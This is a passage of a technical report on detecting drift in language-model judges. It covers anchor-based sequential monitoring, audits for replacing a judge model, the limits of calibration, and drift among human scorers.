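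No alert went off during a five-week test, which is reassuring, but Kong and colleagues did not introduce a known change to see whether the check would catch it. The limit is also imprecise if it rests on three raters, because a standard deviation calculated from three numbers varies a lot by chance. The check needs at least 900 human ratings a week, whereas people score a fixed anchor set once. The major advantage of fresh samples is that they can reveal new kinds of candidates that the judge handles badly.

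### Why repeated testing raises false alarms

Suppose a team re-scores its anchors every month and raises an alarm whenever the change is significant at the 5% level. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is $1 - 0.95^{12}$, or 46%. Testing more often raises this chance, and a team that tests after every new score will almost certainly get a false alarm eventually.

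Li measured false alarms in simulated streams of 1,200 items, with an anchor re-scored after every fifth item. Each time a new anchor score arrived, one detector tested at the 5% level whether a recent window of anchor scores differed from the baseline. When nothing had changed, it still raised an alarm in 75% of streams on one dataset and 67% on another. Li also introduced a change into 60 streams on the first dataset, and in 16 of them the detector raised an alarm before the change happened.

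A team that knows it will test twelve times can divide the 5% by twelve, which raises the required difference from 2 standard errors to about 2.9. This is simple and works well for monthly checks, but it is less suitable for a stream with no planned end, because the team doesn't know how many tests to allow for.

### Accumulating evidence by betting

Li's method lets a team check the results after every score without raising the overall chance of a false alarm. It treats each anchor score as a bet on whether the judge has changed.

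First, the software rescales the gap between judge and human. If the judge gives an anchor the score $y$ and people gave it $h$, both on a scale from 0 to 1, then

$$g = \frac{y - h + 1}{2}$$

A judge that agrees exactly with people gets $g = 0.5$. A judge that gives 0.50 where people gave 0.75 gets 0.375. Before monitoring starts, the original judge scores every anchor, and the average $g$ is the baseline $g_0$. This baseline need not be 0.5, so a judge that was always a little lenient doesn't set off an alarm.

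During monitoring, the software picks an anchor at random after every fifth item and sends it to the current judge. It then multiplies a running total, which starts at 1, by

$$e_i = 1 + \lambda_i\,(g_0 - g_i)$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the size of the bet, which the software must set before it reads the new score. This total grows when the judge scores the anchors lower than before. A second total, with the sign reversed, grows when the judge scores them higher.

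If the judge hasn't changed, $g_i$ equals $g_0$ on average, so the average multiplier is 1 whatever the size of the bet, and the game is fair. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts a fair game with $1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching $100. A total of 100 is therefore strong evidence that the judge has changed.

Li's first dataset has five criteria, and each needs two totals, one for a stricter judge and one for a more lenient one. To keep the chance of any false alarm below $\alpha$, the method divides it equally among all the totals. With $R$ criteria, the alarm level is

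$$\frac{2R}{\alpha}$$

which is $2 \times 5 / 0.1 = 100$ for an overall false-alarm limit of 10%.

Now suppose the judge becomes stricter and lowers every score by 0.10. The rescaled gap falls by 0.05, so with a bet of $\lambda = 1$ each anchor call multiplies the total by 1.05. Reaching 100 takes $\ln 100 / \ln 1.05$, or about 95 calls. At one anchor for every five items, the alarm comes about 470 items after the change.

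Noise delays detection. If the multipliers alternate between 1.20 and 0.90, they still average 1.05, but every two calls multiply the total by only 1.08 instead of 1.1025. The total then reaches 100 after about 120 calls, or 600 items. When noise is large compared with the shift, halving the shift roughly quadruples the number of calls needed to detect it, even with well-chosen bets.

### Deciding whether the judge or the candidates changed

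Li designed the method for a company that monitors a product, such as a chatbot, for drops in quality. A cheap judge scores every response, and a stronger judge scores a random 30%. A separate monitor combines their scores and raises an alarm when quality seems to have dropped. A stricter judge could also cause this alarm, so the software compares the alarm's timing with that of the anchors.

If the quality monitor raises an alarm, the software waits for another $W$ items, called the *guard window*. If the anchors trigger an alarm at any time before the window closes, even before the quality alarm, the verdict is "judge". Otherwise, the verdict is "system", meaning that the product itself got worse. With $W = 300$, a quality alarm at item 800 leads to a "system" verdict only if the anchors have triggered no alarm by item 1,100.

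The anchors don't depend on the product, so a real fall in its quality can't set them off. The more likely error is to blame the product for a change in the judge, which happens when the anchors are too slow. If $\tau_{sys}$ and $\tau_{anc}$ are the positions of the two alarms, the error occurs when

$$\tau_{sys} + W < \tau_{anc}$$

A longer window makes this less likely, but it delays the verdict when the product really has got worse. More frequent anchor calls also help. Scoring more of the product's responses with the strong judge makes it more likely, because a stricter judge then sets off the quality alarm sooner. A team that scores more responses therefore needs more anchor calls too.

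If both the judge and the product have changed, the verdict is "judge". It makes sense to deal with the judge first, because the team has to correct it before measuring the product, but a "judge" verdict doesn't rule out a change in the product.

### Results on two datasets

Li tested the method on HelpSteer2, a set of chatbot responses, and on TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts. Each supplied 1,498 items with human scores. The original judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro. Li simulated 60 streams of 1,200 items for each condition. If a condition included a change, Li introduced it at item 300.

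In the first test, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced the original judge. Li calls this a silent version change, but the new model was also smaller, so the change may not resemble an ordinary update. The new judge was more lenient on nearly every criterion, by up to 0.07 on the 0-to-1 scale. The table shows the number of streams in which the anchors raised an alarm.

| Anchor set | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
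| 200 anchors, one call per 5 items | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| 150 anchors, one call per 8 items | 37 of 60 | 23 of 60 |
| 50 anchors, one call per 20 items | 4 of 60 | 4 of 60 |

The perfect detection result probably includes two alarms that came before the judge changed. In a later comparison of detectors on the same anchor scores, Li gives the method a detection rate of 97% on HelpSteer2, apparently because two of the 60 alarms were early. When the judge didn't change, the method raised a false alarm in 2 of 60 streams on each dataset, well within the 10% limit. An older method, the Page–Hinkley test, raised false alarms almost as rarely but detected the new judge only 8% of the time on HelpSteer2 and 40% on TL;DR.

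The sparse set did badly partly because the stream was too short. With one anchor call per 20 items, the 900 items after the change allow only 45 calls, so the total must grow by almost 11% per call to reach 100. With one call per five items, there are 180 calls, and the total needs to grow by only 2.6% per call.

A small set of anchors can happen to contain mostly items on which the judge didn't change, and calling the judge more often won't fix that. On helpfulness, the new judge gave a different score to 36% of the HelpSteer2 responses, and the average change on the whole dataset was 0.064. If each of the changed scores moved by one step on the scale, the average change on a random set of anchors would have a standard error of about 0.02 with 50 anchors and 0.01 with 200. Li varied the size of the set and the rate of calls together, so the results don't separate the two effects.

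Even with 200 anchors, the median alarm on HelpSteer2 came 498 items after the change. If the judge became more lenient by the 0.33 SD described earlier, a gate meant to keep 30% would let through about 60 extra candidates before the alarm. The team can correct this by re-scoring the stored candidates, unless it has already trained on them.

The new judge was a poor test of attribution. The quality monitor reacts only to falling scores, so a more lenient judge can't set it off, which made it nearly impossible for the method to blame the product. Li therefore ran a second test, giving the original model a stricter prompt with instructions to reserve the top score for flawless work and to choose the lower of two scores when in doubt. Scores fell by up to 0.15 on HelpSteer2 and up to 0.23 on TL;DR. The table shows in how many of 120 streams the method wrongly blamed the product alone. The product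 had also become worse in half of the 120 streams.

| Guard window | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| 50 items | 29 | 5 |
| 150 items | 18 | 1 |
| 300 items | 10 | 0 |

The method did better on TL;DR because the larger shift set off the anchors sooner, after a median of 205 items instead of 370.

Using too few anchors can be worse than missing an alarm, because it can send a team looking for a fault in a product that hasn't changed. In a further test, Li lowered the judge's scores by 0.25 and left the product unchanged. With 50 anchors, one call per 20 items and a guard window of 50, the method wrongly attributed the drop to the product in 48 of 60 streams on HelpSteer2 and 58 of 60 on TL;DR. With 200 anchors and one call per five items, it made this error in none of the HelpSteer2 streams and five of the TL;DR streams.

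### Using anchors at a gate

Li puts the cost of the full set-up at about 64% of the cost of scoring every item with the strong judge, rising to around 70% with the longest guard window. On the same scale, the cheap judge accounts for 12.5%, the strong judge's sample for 30% and the anchors for 20%. Most of the gates described earlier already score every candidate with their main judge, so adding anchors would raise their scoring cost by 20%.

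When a gate works in batches, a simpler method is to score all 200 anchors before each batch, compare each score with the same judge's original score, and hold the batch back if the scores have moved. At the prices Li used, one strong-judge call cost $0.00156, so each check would cost about 31 cents. This avoids the delay of several hundred items, but the team still has to allow for repeated testing, either by dividing the false-alarm rate among the planned checks or by betting. The team can also run the same anchors through a proposed new judge before switching to it.

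Real judges are noisier than those in Li's streams. Li collected each judge's scores once and reused them, so an unchanged judge always gave an anchor the same score. Scale AI's *Smoothing out LLM variance* reports that language-model judges' results on an identical test changed by as much as 10–15% from one day to the next. If all the scores rise or fall together one day, a team that scores the anchors only once can mistake the shift for lasting drift. Scoring the whole set on several days at the start gives a better baseline and shows the team how much daily variation to expect.

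The betting method may also react more slowly after a long quiet period, because the software chooses each bet from the average of past gaps. In Li's streams the judge changed after 60 anchor calls, so 60 more calls were enough to move that average halfway to its new value. If the average covers the whole history and the judge changed after 6,000 quiet calls, the same shift would take another 6,000, and until then the bets would be too small. Restarting the totals every month would help, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm, so the team would have to divide the 10% among the monthly runs.

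Li's method also pools all topics. If a judge changes only on coding questions, and these make up a sixth of the anchors, the average shift is a sixth of the shift on those questions and may take about 36 times as many calls to detect. Keeping a separate total for each of six topics would raise the alarm level from 100 to 600 and leave fewer anchors for each total. A full pass over the set is again easier to interpret for a gate that handles several kinds of work, because the team can look at the change in each topic directly.

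## Testing a new judge model before it replaces the old one

Monitoring with anchors can reveal that a judge has changed, but the changed judge may already have selected candidates by then. A team that plans to replace its judge can compare the old and new models first, if both are still available.

### Keeping the old judge available

A team that rents its judge should request a dated version of the model, which developers call *pinning* the version. OpenAI, for example, has offered GPT-5 both as "gpt-5" and as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". Only the dated name is meant to keep pointing to the same model.

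Even when a team pins the judge to a fixed version, the provider still controls the hardware and software that run it, and either could affect the scores. If the judge has open weights (model files that anyone can download), the team can run it on its own machines for as long as it likes and store a hash of the files to show that they haven't changed.

Providers eventually withdraw the models they rent out. OpenAI's minimum notice is six months for generally available models, three months for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews, with exceptions for safety and compliance. The actual notice can be shorter. On October 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4.1, the judge in its own recipe for self-evolving agents, would shut down three months later. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives a minimum of 60 days, and Claude Opus 4.5 is getting exactly 60, from November 23,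 2026 to January 22, 2027.

Amazon's Bedrock service, which rents out models from many companies, sets its own retirement dates. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle*, most newer models get six months' notice and some get 45 days. Once a model is due for retirement, customers who don't use it for 15 days may lose access early. A team that has switched judges and keeps the old one only for occasional comparisons could lose it this way, so it should run a few anchors through the old judge every week. Bedrock also retires open models. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* lists Llama 3.3 70B for removal on March 30, 2027, though anyone with the weights can keep running it elsewhere.

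Even careful users can lose access to a judge model earlier than expected. During the essay-scoring audit *LLM Judges as Raters*, the researcher Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 on Bedrock between scoring the Portuguese and the English essays, at least six weeks before the model's official removal date.

The *overlap period* is the time between the notice and the shutdown, when a team can still have both judges score the same work. Some settings may not carry over. Anthropic's newer models reject any request that sets a temperature, so a team that ran its old judge at temperature zero can't do the same with one of these. The comparison then measures the new model and the new settings together, as the gate will use them.

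### Origin, order and resolution

Zhang and Yang ran the most detailed test of judge replacement so far. They used a fixed set of 348 research proposals, derived from machine-learning conference submissions, for which human reviewers had recorded scores and flaws. Forty-eight served as anchors (12 clean, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary), and the other 300 formed the pool. Old and new versions of three open models (Qwen, Gemma and Mistral) scored the proposals with the same prompt. Zhang and Yang registered their main analyses in advance and collected 14,882 judge responses.

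In their model of a judge that weights its ratings and adds them up, version $v$ gives proposal $x$ the score

$$s_v(x) = g_v\big(w_v \cdot z(x) + b_v\big)$$

Here $z(x)$ is the list of ratings, $w_v$ contains the weights and $b_v$ is the constant. The function $g_v$ converts the total into a score on the judge's scale, and a higher total always gives a higher score.

If only $b_v$ changes, the scale's *origin* moves and the team can calibrate. If the weights change, the *order* of the candidates can change too, as in the earlier example of soundness and novelty, and the team has to re-score them or keep the old judge. If $g_v$ becomes nearly flat, the new judge loses *resolution* and gives the same score to proposals with very different totals, so the team should withhold the new judge.

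The table shows what happened on the pool. To estimate noise, Zhang and Yang also had each judge score the pool a second time.

| Replacement | Change in average score | Top 30% that changed | Changed when the old judge repeated | Changed when the new judge repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.33 SD more lenient | 37% | 24% | 29% |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.11 SD stricter | 39% | 24% | 11% |
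| Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.45 SD more lenient | 59% | 38% | 3% |

Qwen's change is the closest to a pure shift in the scoring baseline. The new version was more lenient toward weak, middling and strong proposals, and it separated clean anchors from flawed ones better than the old version did.

The new version of Gemma would have passed a check of its average score, since a shift of 0.11 SD could easily be chance. But it scored the weakest third of proposals 0.80 SD lower than the old version did, and the strongest third 0.43 SD higher. A judge that used more of its scale would show the same pattern, so this doesn't prove that the order changed. The rank correlations are better evidence that it did. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.51 between the old and new versions, compared with 0.70 or more when each version was compared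 with itself.

The new order was probably an improvement, because Gemma 4's scores correlated at 0.59 with the human reviewers' soundness scores, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five judges. Even the best available judge can therefore produce scores that can't be used alongside the old ones.

Mistral's new version lost resolution, so 93% of its scores were identical. It failed only at converting its assessments into numbers. Its comments looked normal, with a different justification for each proposal, and listed slightly more defects in the flawed anchors than in the clean ones. Changing the temperature didn't help, but rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored part of the spread. On 48 pieces of Python code, the same version used its scale normally, although it was 0.79 SD more lenient than its predecessor. Teams therefore have to test a new judge on their own kind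 of work and with their own prompt.

Much of the turnover in the top 30% is noise. Zhang and Yang report that replacement added 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral to the average turnover of the two versions. But subtracting that average from the replacement turnover in their table gives about 11, 22 and 39. The reported increases would fit replacement turnovers of roughly 38%, 52% and 34%, and an appendix gives a range of 34% to 52% for the three replacements. With either set of figures, all three replacements changed the top 30% more than noise would, but it is unclear whether Gemma or Mistral changed it more. Mistral's figure is weak evidence anyway, because 86% of pairs were tied and the software's tie-breaking rule chose much of the top 30%.

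Zhang and Yang tested whether more information would help a new judge preserve the old standard. They attached the same list of facts about each proposal to both versions' prompts. The gap between the versions changed by 0.06 SD, which could be chance, and a list of irrelevant facts changed it at least as much.

Replacing a judge with one from another model family is usually even more disruptive. Across the 12 cross-family replacements among these judges, the average score moved by up to 1.6 standard deviations, and 40% to 77% of the top 30% changed.

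### An audit of about 200 calls

Zhang and Yang propose an audit that uses about 200 calls on the anchors and asks three questions in order.

| Question | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Do the scores still discriminate? | More than half of them are identical, or separation is below 0.30 | Withhold the new judge |
| Has the order changed? | The two judges' rankings agree less than either judge's do when it repeats | Re-score, or keep the old judge |
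| Has only the origin moved? | More than 10% of anchors switch between pass and fail | Calibrate |

*Separation* is the difference between the average scores of the clean and flawed anchors, divided by the spread of scores within the groups. Mistral's separation fell from 0.73 to 0.24, close enough to the threshold that the alarm went off in only 51% of resamples of the anchors. The share of identical scores was a much clearer sign.

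Zhang and Yang formalised the thresholds after seeing data from all three replacements, so the audit's success on those three is not independent evidence. In a check that left out one replacement at a time, any threshold from 2% to 12% gave the same results as the 10% threshold. This makes it less likely that they tuned the threshold to fit the data, but three cases are too few to show that it works elsewhere.

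They therefore froze two of the thresholds, for separation and for changed pass decisions, and tried them on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Each model scored the 48 anchors three times. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 SD stricter, separation stayed high at 3.11, and 12.5% of the anchors switched between pass and fail. The audit recommended calibration. In a second test, which replaced DeepSeek's flash model with its pro model, the new judge was 0.42 SD more lenient, so newer judges are evidently not always stricter. The audit again recommended calibration.

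As a check on the first recommendation, both GPT versions were used to score 220 proposals from the pool. The shift was larger there, at 0.73 SD, and 33% of the pass decisions changed. Calibrating on the anchors reduced that share to 19%. Scores from the DeepSeek models were available only for the anchors, so nobody knows whether calibration would have helped with those models.

The same test was not applied to whether the judges rank items in the same order, and it would have given a different answer. On the anchors, Kendall's tau between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 was 0.85, compared with 0.89 and 0.92 between repeat runs of each model. The rule in the table would therefore require re-scoring for this pair, and also for Qwen. Nearly any real change in the judge lowers agreement slightly, so with enough anchors this rule will reject almost every replacement. A more useful measure is how much more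 the selected set changes when the judge is replaced than when the same judge scores twice. For the GPT pair, 27% of the top 30% of proposals changed, compared with 18% when GPT-5.5 scored them twice.

A small audit is better at classifying a change than at measuring it. The anchors understated GPT's shift and overstated Gemma's, which was 0.30 SD on the anchors but 0.11 on the pool. The 12.5% for GPT was only 6 of the 48 anchors, and with two fewer the audit would not have recommended calibration. Zhang and Yang suggest scoring a larger sample of real candidates when a result is near a threshold. They found that about 24 anchors were enough for judges that can still tell clean items from flawed ones, as long as the set includes both. When they drew eight anchors at random, 62% of the draws didn't contain enough of both to calculate the separation.

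### Why calibration can't change the top 30%

Suppose a team replaces each score $x$ with a calibrated score $h(x)$, and $h$ is strictly increasing. For any two candidates,

$$x_i > x_j \iff h(x_i) > h(x_j)$$

When calibration keeps the candidates in the same order, a top-k rule selects the same ones as before. This happened with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, where calibration did not change which proposals were in the top 30%.

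Calibration matters when the cut-off $c$ is fixed. After calibration, a candidate with raw score $x$ passes if $h(x) \ge c$, which is the same as $x \ge h^{-1}(c)$, so calibrating the scores is equivalent to moving the cut-off on raw scores from $c$ to $h^{-1}(c)$.

Some calibration maps are flat in places, which creates ties. *Isotonic regression*, a common method, finds the best-fitting map that never decreases. Suppose people gave an average of 5.5 to the anchors that the judge scored 6, but 5.1 to those it scored 7. If the two groups are the same size, isotonic regression assigns 5.3 to both. Candidates that the judge scored 6 and 7 are then tied, and the team should use the judge's original scores to break the tie.

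Calibration can change which items are selected when different judges scored different parts of the pool. In a simulation with Qwen, Zhang and Yang selected the top 30% of proposals using a mixture of old scores and a limited number of new ones. Converting the old scores to the new scale raised the overlap with the top 30% under a full re-scoring from 78% to 83%. Re-scoring more proposals and using a statistical model for the rest raised the overlap to 90–94%.

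A map can also reorder candidates if it uses more than the score. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) reports better rankings after adding response length, because judges often favour long responses regardless of quality. But in *Quantiles, Not Points*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) found no such gain when they tried 17 ways of calibrating four judges on five datasets. Of the 17 methods, 14 significantly brought the scores closer to people's, but the median rank correlation with human scores was 0.494 both before and after calibration, even though some of the methods could change the order.

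If a new judge gives several candidates the same score, calibration can't separate them, because it turns identical scores into other identical scores. Asking the judge to compare candidates directly may help. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) found that GPT-5 used only about 20 different values on a scale from 0 to 100. On 7,000 pairs of answers, its scores were tied 60% of the time. When Landesberg asked which answer was better instead, ties fell to 4%, and GPT-5's choices achieved 61% of the possible improvement over choosing at random, up from 21%. But pairwise comparison doesn't produce a score to check against a fixed cut-off, so the gate would have to change too.

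### Five version changes in essay scoring

Sunkavalli's audit tests more judges than Zhang and Yang's, on a more familiar task. It covers 12 judges from four companies and 2,377 student essays, of which 1,400 are in English. The other 977, in Portuguese, were written as practice for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, and people had scored them on a scale from 0 to 1,000.

On average, the most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, scored those essays 30 points higher than people did, and the strictest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored them 189 points lower. Yet the judges' correlations with the human scores ranged only from 0.47 to 0.56, so a team that chose its judge by correlation would not have noticed a difference in severity of more than a fifth of the scale.

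The 12 judges included five pairs of older and newer models. Severity shifted in all five by more than chance would explain.

| Replacement | Change in average score (out of 1,000) | Change in kappa with human scores (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
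| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 |

Two consecutive updates of Claude Sonnet moved in opposite directions, so a team can't predict the next shift from the last one.

The results refuted Sunkavalli's prediction of "silent drift", in which a judge's severity changes while its agreement with people stays the same. Agreement also changed in four of the five cases, and the fifth was inconclusive. A team that watches only agreement may therefore notice that the judge has changed, but it won't learn whether the judge became stricter or more lenient, or by how much.

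Sunkavalli's second prediction, that correcting each judge's severity would change which judges agreed best with people, also failed. Some judges adjacent in the ranking swapped places, but the largest reversal was 0.029 on kappa, and a reversal had to reach 0.107 to rule out chance. Smaller effects could still exist. The result suggests that a team can choose a judge by its agreement with people and correct its severity afterwards, at least when the candidates differ clearly in agreement.

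To see where the differences in scores came from, Sunkavalli divided up the variance for the Portuguese essays:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays, including their topics | 60.2% |
| The judge's overall severity | 16.7% |
| The judge's severity on particular topics | 1.0% |
| The judge's view of particular essays | 14.3% |
| Repeated scoring by the same judge | 7.8% |

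A constant correction for each judge could remove the 16.7%. Averaging three runs would reduce the 7.8% to 2.6%. Neither would reduce the 14.3%, which comes from judges disagreeing about particular essays.

This also explains why repeated scoring made the judges steadier without making them accurate. The repeatability of the average of $k$ runs is

$$\phi(k) = \frac{\sigma^2_{essay}}{\sigma^2_{essay} + \sigma^2_{run}/k}$$

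where $\sigma^2_{essay}$ is the variance between essays and $\sigma^2_{run}$ the variance between runs on the same essay. With the average figures for the panel, this gives about 0.88 for one run and 0.96 for three. Severity doesn't appear in the formula, so a judge can be 189 points too strict and still have a repeatability close to 1. On three of the four sets of English essays, even the most accurate judge was further from the human scores than two trained raters were from each other.

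### A 20-essay check

Sunkavalli also tested a cheap way to detect a change of version. Both versions score the same essays, and a paired *t*-test examines the differences:

$$t = \frac{\bar{d}}{SD_d/\sqrt{m}}$$

Here $\bar{d}$ is the average difference over $m$ essays, and $SD_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences. Each essay is compared with itself, so the large differences in quality between essays cancel.

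With 20 essays, the check had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger shifts. The 19-point shift between the two Opus versions needed about 100. To plan a check of this kind, a team can use the approximation that detecting a shift of $\Delta$ with 80% probability takes

$$m \approx \left(\frac{2.8\,SD_d}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

items. If the standard deviation of the differences is 47 points, the lowest in Sunkavalli's data, a 19-point shift takes about 48 essays. The team should decide first what size of shift would matter at its cut-off.

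The check measures only the average, so it would probably have missed Gemma's replacement, where the versions judged individual proposals very differently but had similar averages.

### How much calibration recovers

Sunkavalli measured the judges' severity, then tried to correct it using up to 100 human-scored essays. Before calibration, the judges' typical error (root-mean-square) on other essays was 191 points. Subtracting each judge's average error on the human-scored essays reduced this to 167 points with 10 essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100, so most of the benefit came from the first 10.

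The effect on pass decisions was larger. At a cut-off of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. After calibration on 100 anchors, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. The share of wrong decisions fell from 57% to 26%, which is still far too high for a gate without human review. Some of the remaining errors may be in the human scores, which came from online correction platforms and not from a panel of trained raters. For a filter on training data, the increase in wrong passes could matter more than the fall in wrong fails.

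Calibrating each version separately also prevents a change of judge from looking like a change in quality. If Sonnet 4.5 and then Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays, the average score would fall by 133 points. With 100 anchors for each version, the apparent change was −0.1 points on average, and a single calibration would usually be within 13 points of the truth.

Simple corrections seem safer when anchors are scarce. A linear map, which can stretch the scores as well as shift them, reduced Sunkavalli's typical error to 154 points, while matching the whole distribution of scores, as RULERS does, left an error of 178. With 40 anchors, Zhang and Yang's best map for Qwen lowered the average error in predicting the new version's scores only from 0.83 to 0.81 points, and for Gemma every map did worse than leaving the scores alone. Subasic and colleagues rank a form of distribution matching first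 overall, but they had hundreds of human-scored items for each map and only five possible scores to match, both of which make a detailed map easier to estimate.

Calibration can do harm when the anchors cover too little of the scale. In an earlier attempt with 24 anchors, the old Gemma had scored them all between 6 and 8, a range too narrow to estimate a slope. The fitted line then widened the gap on other proposals from 0.06 SD to 0.74 SD.

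Calibration can also squeeze scores together. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) describes three judges that rated medical diagnoses more strictly than a panel of experts. Isotonic regression on 300 expert scores removed the average difference. But the scale ended at 5, so raising the scores left less room between good and excellent diagnoses.

A calibration may not hold when the rubric changes. When Sunkavalli asked the judges for one overall score instead of five separate ones on the same essays, their severity shifted by −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores. Rewording the rubric mostly preserved the judges' order from lenient to strict in Portuguese, but not in English.

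The audit has other limits. All the judges ran on Bedrock, so a shift could come from how Bedrock ran a model or from the model itself. Sunkavalli added the tests of calibration and of the 20-essay check after registering the main study, so they are exploratory. Many current judges reason at length before scoring, but the judges in the audit had to answer within 100 tokens, which is too few for that.

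### Newer and larger judges aren't reliably better

A team might accept a change in standard if the new judge were at least more accurate. Yang and colleagues tested whether upgrades improve accuracy. They compared four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax, from M2 to M2.7, on four datasets with human labels. In three of the datasets, the judges had to choose the better of two responses.

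Moving from the smallest Qwen to the 4-billion-parameter version raised accuracy from 46% to 62% on LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading comparisons, and also raised it on a sample of general chatbot conversations. After Yang and colleagues corrected for running 18 tests, no other step between neighbouring models produced a significant gain on any of the three comparison datasets. Neighbouring MiniMax releases never differed by more than 2.2 percentage points.

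The largest Qwen model scored lower than the smallest on two datasets (76.9% against 77.9%, and 53.0% against 59.5%). Both differences could be due to chance, but neither suggests that a model almost 20 times larger was the better judge. The more accurate judges were less biased, but MiniMax M2.7 still changed 14.7% of its verdicts on LLMBar when the two responses swapped places.

A new judge's release date or parameter count is no substitute for testing it. In the study, Gemma 4 was much better than Gemma 3 at telling clean proposals from flawed ones, but Mistral Small 3.2 was worse than 3.1. The study covers only these two model families, and a team replacing a much weaker judge may well see a large gain.

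### The swap, step by step

These results suggest the following order of work. The numbers of items are starting points, and no study has tested the whole procedure.

1. Save the old judge's scores as soon as the provider announces a shutdown. Have the old judge score about 48 anchors three times and about 200 recent candidates twice. The repeated scores show how much of any later difference is noise.
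2. Write down the rubric, the settings and the results that would lead to each action before seeing any scores from the new judge. Choose two or three possible replacements, because the one that the provider recommends may fail.
3. Have each replacement score the anchors three times with the same rubric and blinding. Reject it if more than half of its scores are identical or if it can't tell good anchors from bad ones. If a new prompt fixes the problem, treat the model with that prompt as a new judge and start this step again.
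4. Compare the replacement with the human scores, separately for each important kind of work. It should agree with people at least as well as the old judge does.
5. Have the replacement score the 200 recent candidates twice, and count how many enter or leave the selected set. If the turnover is clearly greater than when either judge repeats its own scoring, re-score every candidate that is still in contention, including the version in use.
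6. If the gate has a fixed cut-off, calibrate the new scores against the human ones, using anchors from the whole scale. Then check the false passes and false fails on human-scored items that played no part in the calibration. A top-k gate with one judge for the whole pool can skip this step.
7. Switch between selection rounds, never during one. Store the judge's version with every score, and record a new baseline for monitoring with the anchors.
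8. Keep running the old judge on the anchors and on a small sample of new candidates until it shuts down, in case the new judge behaves differently on work that the test didn't include.

Steps 1 to 5 take 1,088 calls for one replacement. At the price Li paid per call to a strong judge, those calls would cost less than $2, so the human scores for the anchors are the main expense.

If no replacement has passed by the shutdown date, a team can run an open model itself, provided one passes the same test, or have people make the decisions until a suitable judge is available. Using the best of the failed models would be reasonable only for a rough filter whose mistakes the team can reverse later.

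## Keeping human scorers steady

Anchor sets and calibration both treat human scores as fixed, but people's standards change too. If the people who score new anchors in December are more lenient than those who scored the old ones in June, a judge that hasn't changed will seem to have become stricter. Teams that have people choose training examples or approve new agent versions face the same problem directly.

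### How people's standards move

Scorers can drift while working through a single batch. Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, analysed the scoring of the 2002 Advanced Placement exam in English literature, which American students take for college credit. Some raters' accuracy changed as the scoring progressed, and others began to use the score scale differently. A rater who stops giving the highest and lowest scores can change who passes without changing the average much.

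Individual scorers can also be inconsistent over time even when the group is steady. *Rater effects on essay scoring* (Leckie and Baird, 2011) found that new raters, experienced raters and team leaders were similarly accurate and changed in similar ways over time, but that individual raters varied significantly from one time to another.

An item's score can depend on the item before it. An average answer may look good after three poor ones, or the scorer may give it a similarly low score out of habit. England's Qualifications and Curriculum Authority had not been able to measure this effect in the national tests because markers worked on paper, with each school's scripts together. Its *Research into marking quality* (2009) suggested that on-screen marking could split a school's scripts among several markers. An AI team can do the equivalent by mixing outputs from all its candidates and giving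 each scorer a different random order. One item can still affect the next, but the effect won't consistently help one candidate.

Scorers also forget what they agreed on. No rubric covers every case, so a team might decide in March that a correct answer with a broken link loses one point. By June, half the team may have forgotten, and newer members may never have heard of it. The team should write such decisions into the rubric at its next revision.

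The average score also falls when a strict scorer replaces a lenient one, even if neither has changed how they score. Incentives can affect scores too, as they did at the clinics that inflated patients' first scores.

### The many-facet Rasch model

Researchers who study educational tests often use the *many-facet Rasch model* to separate the severity of scorers from the quality of the work. Suppose scorer $j$ gives output $n$ a score on criterion $i$ of the rubric. The model describes how likely the scorer is to choose level $k$ over the level just below it:

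$$\log\frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - s_j - \tau_k$$

- $P_{nijk}$ is the probability of level $k$, and $P_{nij(k-1)}$ that of the level below.
- $\theta_n$ is the quality of the output.
- $\delta_i$ is the difficulty of the criterion, which is higher if outputs rarely do well on it.
- $s_j$ is the scorer's severity, which is positive for a strict scorer, as before.
- $\tau_k$ is the threshold for level $k$, or how hard it is in general to get from level $k-1$ to level $k$.

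Suppose $\theta_n - \delta_i - \tau_k = 0.5$ for the step from a 3 to a 4. When choosing between those two levels, a scorer with severity 0 will give the 4 about 62% of the time, and a scorer with severity 1 will give it about 38% of the time.

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) uses a version of the model in which each scorer has their own thresholds, $\tau_{jk}$. A scorer whose thresholds are far apart gives extreme scores only to very good or very bad work. Separate thresholds therefore let the model distinguish a strict scorer from one who sticks to the middle of the scale.

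To detect drift, the team divides the scoring into periods and replaces $s_j$ with $s_{jt}$, a separate severity for each scorer in each period. It can then compare the change with its uncertainty:

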